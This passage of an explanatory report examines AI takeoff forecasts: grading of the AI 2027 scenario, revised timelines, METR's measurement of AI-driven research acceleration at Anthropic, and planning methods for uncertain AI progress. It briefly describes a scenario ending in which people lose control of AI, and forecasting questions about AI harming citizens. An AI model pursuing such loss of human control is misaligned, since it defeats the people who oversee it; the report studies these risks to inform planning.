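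Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion shows why forecasting takeoff requires at least a rough calculation. A machine that is better at designing machines may well design a better one, but an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because the new machine could be 20% better at research and face a problem that is 30% harder. Progress accelerates only if research ability grows faster than the problems get harder. Sceptics need a calculation too. They may be right that a chip shortage would slow research, but research might already be 30 times as fast by then.

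Working through the equations has also corrected plausible beliefs on both sides that a debate conducted only in prose could easily miss. Full automation isn't enough for an explosion if returns are below 1. It may not be necessary either, because in Tadepalli's model progress can accelerate while people still do a shrinking share of the tasks.

The strongest objection to takeoff models is that their estimates look like measurements. A critic of the AI Futures Project's earlier work worried that some readers would see pages of numbers, feel unable to argue with them and be convinced. A member of the team sympathised and replied that many of the simulations contain no explosion. That reply addresses the charge that the model assumes its conclusion, but not the worry that its numbers look too precise. Lifland used his judgement to raise the chance of superintelligence within three years from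 43% to 60% and to cut the median wait by more than half. Adjusting for known omissions is sensible, but the final percentages depend at least as much on his judgement as on the equations.

Takeoff models are more reliable as conditional arguments than as forecasts. If AI does all the research, returns stay at about 1.4, and neither chips nor training time is a constraint, progress would become ten times as fast within one and a half to three years, depending on how much extra researchers help. A government can ask which of those assumptions is weakest and prepare for the case where they all hold, but it shouldn't treat Lifland's 30% chance of a one-year takeoff as a tested probability.

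Better evidence on some of the assumptions would be fairly easy to gather. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also give extra AI labour to randomly chosen teams and compare the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how researchers spend their time and how companies divide their spending between people and computing. AI's ability to set research directions is the hardest part to observe early. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for it and warn that evidence of progress may appear only shortly before full automation.

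## How AI 2027 and its models have fared

Nobody can grade a takeoff forecast before a takeoff, but forecasters can already check their predictions for 2025 and 2026. The AI Futures Project is the best case study because it published a detailed scenario and several models of the same events, then graded them in public. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote an older scenario, and the last year it covers is almost over.

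### Two scenarios, four years apart

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It describes, year by year, the most plausible detailed future he could come up with. The *AI 2027* team credits it with predicting $100 million training runs, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and AI systems that reason step by step before they answer.

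The 2021 story also got some things wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was already beating most human players in late 2022. He also expected AI to make propaganda much more powerful. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. The team pointed out in a reply that *AI 2027* hardly dealt with propaganda before mid-2026, so this counts against the 2021 story and not *AI 2027*.

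*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company that automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and people lose control of the AI. In the other, it slows down long enough to make the AI safe, and power ends up with a small group of technology executives and American officials. Kokotajlo considered *AI 2027* more speculative than the earlier scenario, which had mostly extended ordinary trends. *AI 2027* extends such trends for about two years before its intelligence explosion begins.

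AI 2027 puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, earlier than the team's median forecasts. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and other members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

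One commenter pointed out that a scenario written step by step also tends to place events too early. If ten steps each have a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four, a writer who always picks the most likely duration gets a ten-month scenario. The average total is 19 months, because a step can run far over its most likely duration but can't take less than zero time.

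### A grade of 65%

In early 2026 the AI 2027 team checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if reality moved as fast as the scenario, 0.5 if half as fast and 2 if twice as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, a leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. Progress on a test can be compared in points instead of months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, was 72% at publication, and the team predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13.

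Other quantities did better. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, though the team doubted that any company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Averages across categories of prediction put progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which the team summarised as roughly 65%.

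A pace turns into dates by a simple division:

real wait = wait in the scenario ÷ pace

In the scenario, takeoff runs from about the beginning to the end of 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that, it estimated that takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

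Estimates of how fast AI was progressing relative to AI 2027's scenario rose as more data came in. By July 2026 a preliminary analysis put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 70%, takeoff would end in January 2029, and at 90% in March 2028. Both dates assume that the pace of 2025 and 2026 continues through takeoff. That assumption is doubtful because people were still doing most of the research when the team measured the pace.

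Kokotajlo's own median also implied a pace of about 65% to 75%. If he expected in April 2025 that the explosion would come around the middle of 2028, and the scenario put it around the middle of 2027, reality should have moved at about 70% of the scenario's speed. The scenario therefore did well as a report of its authors' beliefs, but judged by the same pace, its dates were too early for readers who took the title as a prediction.

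### What self-grading can miss

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from the autumn of 2025, had graded the scenario more generously. It concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, so progress was about a month behind. Since the scenario was five months old in August, five months' worth of progress had taken six months, a pace of 83%.

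Two grades can differ this much without anyone cheating. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate the result. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They disclosed these figures but thought them a worse indicator. The choice of method changed the grade by as much as five months of new data did.

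How accurate the forecast looks also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's widely shared graph, which contained an error. The first comparison is a fairer test of the team's reasoning, but the second is more relevant to someone who saw the graph and made plans.

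Some predictions concern things that nobody outside the companies can see, such as uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Uplift got a very poor grade, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was about where the scenario had started. The grade therefore compares two of the team's own guesses. Second Thoughts points out that uplift stood at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall 65% came largely from figures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. The team replied that revenue, which the critic put at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Revenue is fair evidence of usefulness to customers, but it doesn't measure uplift, on which the scenario's second half depends.

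Grading the qualitative predictions took even more judgment. The scenario predicted AI agents that would book things for people but struggle to find many users, which Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably count as correct. It also predicted coding agents that would take instructions through workplace chat programs. The two graders found that agents had become more autonomous but saw no especially heavy use of chat programs, and they judged the prediction right in spirit. A hostile grader could mark the same prediction wrong. Grading a scenario sentence by sentence also cannot penalise it for leaving out important events.

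Comparing the scenario with other forecasts helps show whether 65% is good. Respondents to a forecasting survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81%, so they too were overoptimistic. They underestimated the leading companies' total revenue by about half, while the scenario was close for OpenAI's. This suggests that the team knew something other forecasters didn't, at least about revenue, but two quantities over nine months are a small sample.

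### Eighteen months of changing dates

The scenario's text stays fixed, but the team has changed its models. In December 2025 it replaced its first timelines model with the AI Futures Model, whose equations appear in the section on takeoff. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

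The dates then began to move back. The medians below are the authors' own forecasts for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of 2026** | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| **April 2026** | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| **August 2026** | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the move in April. METR had revised its tasks and tested new models, and the time horizon had kept growing quickly. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. It is a judgement about what automation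 requires, which cannot be measured from the trend.

In August the team added coding uplift and revenue to its methods and described its timelines as only slightly shorter. It also changed the model so that a company must train a new system before benefiting from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The largest revision came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expects the earliest dates on the team, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all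 white-collar work would exist before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The evidence that influenced them most was a study METR had published five days earlier.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and arranged about 15 interviews with important staff, but refused a few requests. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but receives free access to AI companies' models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

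The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders could hardly have found this themselves, because three of the models in the data were unreleased. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included new models. According to thezvi, a reader with data on only the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

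The choice of index also affects the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, but guessed that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks that AI does autonomously. Those skills matter most for automating research, but they are also the easiest to train, so Anthropic's index may overstate how much AI progress has sped up in other areas.

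A speed-up doesn't show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the explanation. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

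AI progress had recently accelerated for a different reason. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, a new kind of AI system. People can invent such systems, and so speed up progress, without much help from AI.

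METR also cautioned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. If the normal rate were 20% higher than METR's baseline, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. The 1.9 estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen again very recently.

Staff opinion agreed with the benchmarks but adds little to them. Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain in informal polls, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means that a company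 would be equally happy with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author thought this very unlikely for the models of that time.

Even a real twelvefold gain in productivity would produce a much smaller overall speed-up. If people supply a third of research effort and computing power the rest, as in one estimate from the section on takeoff, making people 12 times as productive multiplies effort by the cube root of 12, or 2.3. For a 1.7-fold speed-up, they would need to be about five times as productive. Lifland and colleagues also warn, without giving these numbers, that a 1.7-fold speed-up requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in productivity.

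The study's main weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

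METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had reached an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself, two years of progress in one year. Anthropic reported in August that they hadn't. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A paid consultant trying to please a client would probably have avoided that conclusion, though this doesn't prove that the 80% figure is right.

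### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Three weeks before METR's study appeared, another leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, had reported almost the opposite. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), DeepMind found no significant acceleration of research as a whole, partly on the basis of a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. The share of changes that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

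DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. Since 1 April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is a 30% increase, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference wasn't statistically significant after six months of data, so DeepMind couldn't distinguish it from chance, but a real speed-up of that size remains possible. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more investment and computing power, so in DeepMind's account a driver had changed rather than the dynamics.

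By the end of November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the Financial Times that AI's growing role in building its successors was behind the recent jump in Gemini's abilities, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). He gave no figure for the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). The technology may have advanced in the six weeks between the two statements, or the statements may have had different purposes. The company has to defend a conclusion that risk is low in a safety report, but can use an interview to tell readers that it is catching up with its rivals. The October document deserves more weight because it gives numbers that others could dispute.

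Anthropic may also be ahead of Google in using AI for research. If so, METR's finding is about one company. It can inform a forecast for "the leading company", but a forecast for the industry would need further evidence.

### A result with a probability under 4%

METR's figure gave the AI Futures Model its first serious test. To compare the two, Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the acceleration that came from AI. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives

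1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

They then checked what their August forecasts had implied for November. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by then. A 1.7-fold speedup was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February the scenario had received one of its worst grades on uplift, a closely related quantity.

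How much this result should lower a reader's trust in the model depends on which rival models they had considered. A reader who was 80% confident in the model, and gave the other 20% to a rival that put the chance of such a speed-up at 30%, would now be about 35% confident in the first model. A reader with no rival in mind could conclude only that something was wrong, because they would have no other model to put more confidence in.

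The test is also less conclusive than a single percentage suggests. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the whole speed-up becomes 1.24 to 2.6 if AI is responsible for 80% of it. A value of 1.24 would have been much less surprising under the model, and so would 1.45, the value if AI is responsible for only half of the measured speed-up. The evidence for the 80% figure is mostly secret, so an outsider can't tell how likely those lower values are.

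If METR is about right, the error was in the model's dynamics. Growth in computing power, which the model takes as an input, hadn't sped up in a way that could explain the result, so a better forecast of chip orders or investment would not have helped. The model was wrong about how strongly better AI speeds up research, an effect the team had revised downwards in December 2025. It may also have been wrong about how good the best AI already was, because the team couldn't see Anthropic's unreleased models. Lifland and colleagues looked at changes to the parameters and equations that might explain the miss, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

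### Conditioning on the new figure

The team did not know what had gone wrong, but it still estimated new dates in two ways. First, it *conditioned* the existing model on the result by keeping only the simulations in which the speed-up from AI was about 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for reaching the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the post.

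Conditioning is the right way to use new evidence if the true process is among the simulations. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs reach 1.7, conditioning leaves fewer than 400, and in those runs several parameters happened to be extreme in the same direction. Some of those parameters also make the later stages fast. But if the real cause was something the equations leave out, such as a method that speeds up today's research and then stops helping, no run contains it and conditioning will keep the wrong runs.

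The result also depends on which observations the team uses. The dates became later when it required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. As a rough calculation, going from 1.2 to 1.7 raises the gain over unaided progress from 0.2 to 0.7, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. If that continued, progress with AI would be nearly four times as fast as unaided progress by early June 2027. If the May figure had been 1.4, the doubling time would be 7.4 months and progress would reach the same speed in early 2028. Nobody measured the May figure with the care METR took for October.

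The second way was to extend recent trends without the full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| **AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match 1.7** | February 2027 |
| **Straight-line growth in AI's research taste at the recent pace** | July or September 2027 |
| **Growing gain in uplift from each point on the capability index** | July or December 2027 |
| **Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation** | Late 2027 |
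| **Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report** | Mid-2028 |

The team also used a toy model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Most takeoff studies couldn't settle whether it can.

Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the team considers them cautious. But if progress in the past year was unusually fast, their dates could be too early. All of them assume that the recent rate will hold for another eight to twenty months and that the team has put the threshold for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the right place. Several also use Anthropic's own figures, including the staff reports that METR considered very weak. The range from July 2027 to mid-2028 therefore understates the uncertainty, as did the agreement between the team's three methods in August.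 thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd also extended Anthropic's automation data and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Because Todd used the same data, his result checks the team's arithmetic but adds little independent evidence.

The authors forecast some time in 2027 instead of adopting the model's February date, which gives the simple trends a good deal of weight. That seems sensible, since the model had just failed a test and the trends at least start from the new data.

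### What one team's record can show

It is too early to conclude that the *AI 2027* scenario was a better forecast than the team's December model. *AI 2027* put the intelligence explosion in 2027, the December model, which replaced the team's first one, moved it years later, and the team has now returned to 2027. But the scenario's date came from the same people's judgement and an earlier model, and several of them didn't believe it when they published it. Neither an Automated Coder nor a Superhuman AI Researcher exists yet, and if 2027 passes without either, the December model will again look like the better forecast.

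A median that moves later and then earlier does not show incompetence, because forecasts should change when evidence arrives. These changes were also small compared with the authors' stated uncertainty. In August the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution for the Automated Coder covered more than three years, and Lifland's covered 43 years. Ranges as wide as Lifland's are honest but almost impossible to prove wrong within a decade, so they will do little to build a track record.

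Most of the team's dozens of predictions depend on how fast language models improve, so they will tend to fail or succeed together. If they were independent, about one in 25 events given a 4% probability should happen anyway, and a single surprise would reveal little about the team's calibration. Because they aren't, the record is closer to two or three independent tests of the method. The predictions also come from one team, so their accuracy can't be used to separate the merits of scenarios or models from the skill of the people who wrote them. The November revision had the same problem, since the people who built the model also judged how badly it had missed.

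The failure in November is enough on its own to show that a detailed model of AI research, built by well-informed people and revised three months earlier, can be badly wrong about the current strength of its central feedback. It also shows an advantage of putting probabilities on intermediate quantities. The model gave a probability for the speed-up, so the team found out within days that its account of how AI speeds up research needed correcting. If the team had published only a date for the Automated Coder, the mistake could have stayed hidden for years. The scenario gave no probability for the speed-up, so METR's figure could only show whether the scenario was ahead of or behind schedule.

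## Using scenarios and models together

The AI Futures Project applied both methods to the same events, and some researchers think choosing between them is a mistake. Sarma and colleagues want governments to build forecasting into scenario planning, because a forecast alone often doesn't help anyone decide what to do. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new policy would change that chance. If the official describes a future in which the policy exists, a forecaster can estimate how likely the event would be in that future.

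In *Dealing with deep uncertainty*, Schmitt Olabisi treats running a computer model thousands of times as one way of producing scenarios, so the boundary between the methods isn't sharp. People who combine them sometimes start with a scenario and use a model to work out its consequences. Planners also sometimes run the model first to find out which scenarios they need.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

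AI forecasters use conditions much as climate scientists use emissions paths, but they usually use only one. Lifland and colleagues made their August 2026 forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. Their November forecast, that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

That phrase is a scenario in four words. To get an overall probability, a forecaster also needs the opposite scenario and the chance of each. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by a given date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall probability is

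0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

A model of AI progress could supply the 60%. It could perhaps supply the 10% too, if the forecaster can express the slowdown as an input, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. The slowdown would have to be specific, because a three-month delay and a ten-year treaty would give very different answers. The 30% is a judgement about politics, which a model of AI progress would not produce. Raising it to 50% lowers the overall figure to 35%, so a forecaster should publish all three numbers to let readers who disagree about the politics recalculate the result.

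The calculation can also go wrong because governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly, so the futures without a slowdown will tend to be those in which progress was slower anyway. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that AI left alone would reach the milestone in time in 90% of the fast futures and 30% of the slow ones. The average is 60%, as before. If governments intervene in half of the fast futures but only a tenth of the slow ones, the overall chance of intervention is again 30%. But the chance of reaching the milestone without intervention is then only 51%, and the overall probability is 39% instead of 45%.

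Lifland and colleagues' two wordings can therefore have different answers. "As fast as is technically feasible" refers to what would happen if nobody were allowed to interfere, and the answer in the example is 60%. "If there is no slowdown" could mean the same thing, but it could also refer to the futures in which nobody happens to interfere, where the answer is 51%. A model that treats policy as an outside driver gives the 60% figure. Multiplying that figure by the chance of no slowdown, as in the simple sum, is correct only if politics doesn't respond to progress.

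Conditional forecasts can also be hard to grade. If governments slow AI development in 2027, nobody will know whether a Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise have arrived that year. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, in the same post as their forecast, so they hope its condition of no slowdown turns out to be false. If it does, their forecasting will have to be judged on quantities measured before the slowdown, such as how much AI was speeding up research.

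### Searching a model for failures

A planner who doesn't trust any single equation can use exploratory modelling to find out which futures would defeat a policy. Researchers at RAND developed a procedure for this called *robust decision making*. In outline, it works like this:

1. The people affected by a decision agree on the options and on what would count as failure.
2. Analysts run a model under thousands of combinations of parameters and, ideally, several different sets of equations.
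3. They collect the runs in which a policy fails and look for what those runs have in common.
4. They describe that set of conditions in words, as a scenario.
5. The planners change the policy to cope with it, and the analysts run the model again.

According to Schmitt Olabisi, the participants also discard futures that nobody can logically explain. Nobody has to say how likely each run is. The scenarios come from the policy's weak points, so planners don't need to guess in advance which uncertainties will matter most.

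A small version can use the earlier example, in which the target is 12 doublings of the time horizon away. Suppose a government plans to start setting up a licensing system after six doublings, and the setup will take 24 months. The policy fails if AI reaches the target before the system is ready. The table shows how many months the last six doublings take under three equations and six values for the length of the first doubling.

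| First doubling | Constant time per doubling | Time falls 5% per doubling | Time falls 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| **4 months** | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| **5 months** | 30 | 19 | 12 |
| **6 months** | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| **7 months** | 42 | 27 | 17 |
| **8 months** | 48 | 31 | 20 |

The policy fails in 11 of the 18 cases. If doublings don't speed up, it fails only when the first one takes three months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it fails however slowly progress starts. The planners could describe the dangerous cases as a future in which early doublings seem slow but later ones happen too fast for them to react. This is more useful than a scenario called "fast progress" because it shows that slow progress today isn't enough to make waiting safe.

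The planners might respond by passing the law and hiring the main staff now, which would leave nine months of work after the sixth doubling. The revised policy fails in only one case, where the first doubling takes three months and the times shrink by 10%. The planners can ask whether protection against that case is worth its cost. They shouldn't read 11 failures in 18 cases as a 61% chance of failure, because adding more slow cases to the table would lower that share without making failure any less likely.

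Climate economists have used part of this procedure. They use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate, to work out how quickly to cut emissions, but researchers disagree about how to represent the parts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests policies across many versions of such models. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each version but not over the versions themselves, because there is no strong consensus on how likely each is to be correct. It then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, the rule National Grid has used, and finds that allowing for disagreement between models favours faster emissions cuts.

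This application searches for a robust policy but doesn't describe the failures as scenarios. Its mix of methods is still a good example for AI forecasting, since modellers could average over possible values of a doubling time that METR has measured and keep rival takeoff equations separate.

The best policy also depends on the decision rule. An older rule, max-min, picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that it is often too conservative. In the licensing example, the decision would depend entirely on the one case with seven months to spare. Regret is less extreme because a future that is terrible under every policy has less influence on the choice. According to the same paper, no method for this kind of uncertainty gives policymakers a single robust answer.

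### Choosing questions that are worth forecasting

A scenario about 2100 can't be scored for decades, but forecasters can ask which earlier events would make it more likely. Useful events are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them, using the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

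Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to score. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several things to its people, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

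Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or didn't happen. The team used the answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, which reflects how much a forecaster expects to learn from the result. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 10%, so its absence must lower it to about 1.1%. On average, learning the result moves the forecast by 1.6 percentage points. A more dramatic event might raise the risk to 80%, but if it has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, the average movement is less than 0.2 points. (The team's own measure is more complicated, but it also gives a low score to events that are very unlikely.)

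The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. The most informative question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

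The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because people there choose questions for many reasons, and few are trying to learn about extinction. A planner who uses popular questions as signposts will therefore probably learn little about it, which is the study's point. Even the best new question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

The value of information also depends on what forecasters *expect* to change their minds. They may not change their minds when the time comes, or may be wrong to do so. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when questions start to resolve in 2030. Their sample was small and included only experts who were very worried about AI and superforecasters who were fairly sceptical. Superforecasters seemed to learn most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also seemed to care whether developers had aligned advanced AI with human intentions.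 Planners who ask only one group may therefore choose signposts that wouldn't persuade the other.

### What would follow from faster AI research

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute that asked conditional questions about the nearer future. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting its progress estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018.

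The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The answers changed little when participants assumed a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected such a score by 2027.

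METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but this is probably true only if the AI systems succeed. If the superforecasters gave success a 20% chance, their overall forecast of 8% would imply a 5.5% chance of a threefold acceleration if the systems failed. The experts barely changed their forecast given success, so they should barely change it given failure and would stay at about 20%, leaving the gap slightly wider than before. This arithmetic is approximate, because group medians don't have to combine the way one person's probabilities do. Still, a planner choosing a signpost should ask what each side would think if it never appeared.

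The study also covered four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and doubted AGI would have such effects so soon, because of physical limits and because people would intervene.

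Even from 18 people, this result is useful for writing scenarios. The two groups could nearly agree about research and still disagree enormously about society. A set of AI scenarios therefore needs to vary both, because varying only the speed of research would leave out most of what the groups disagreed about.

Scoring the main question will take work. METR defines the growth in effective compute between two AI models as how much more computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. Comparing very different models requires a panel of experts, which is so far hypothetical. METR's 2026 finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't settle the question, because it covers one company, uses a different measure, and, according to thezvi, has a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024.

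The finding makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did to the median superforecaster. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028. If effective compute grew at twice the old rate in the first year and four times that rate in the second, it would grow by six years' worth in two years, and the answer would be yes.

### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising plans around a predicted date. They compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan. Defence planners choose contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation, without waiting for everyone to agree on the probability of such a conflict. Forecasts help planners decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

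The next step is to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and ways of tracking their progress are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if timelines are short, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense mainly if they are long. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that early preparation can do harm, because badly designed rules can protect large companies from competition and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

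They also recommend different triggers for different policies:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a system that can help to design a dangerous pathogen is a problem before anyone sells it.
- Support for research and computing should continue whatever the forecasts say, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to build the benefit and retraining systems years beforehand.

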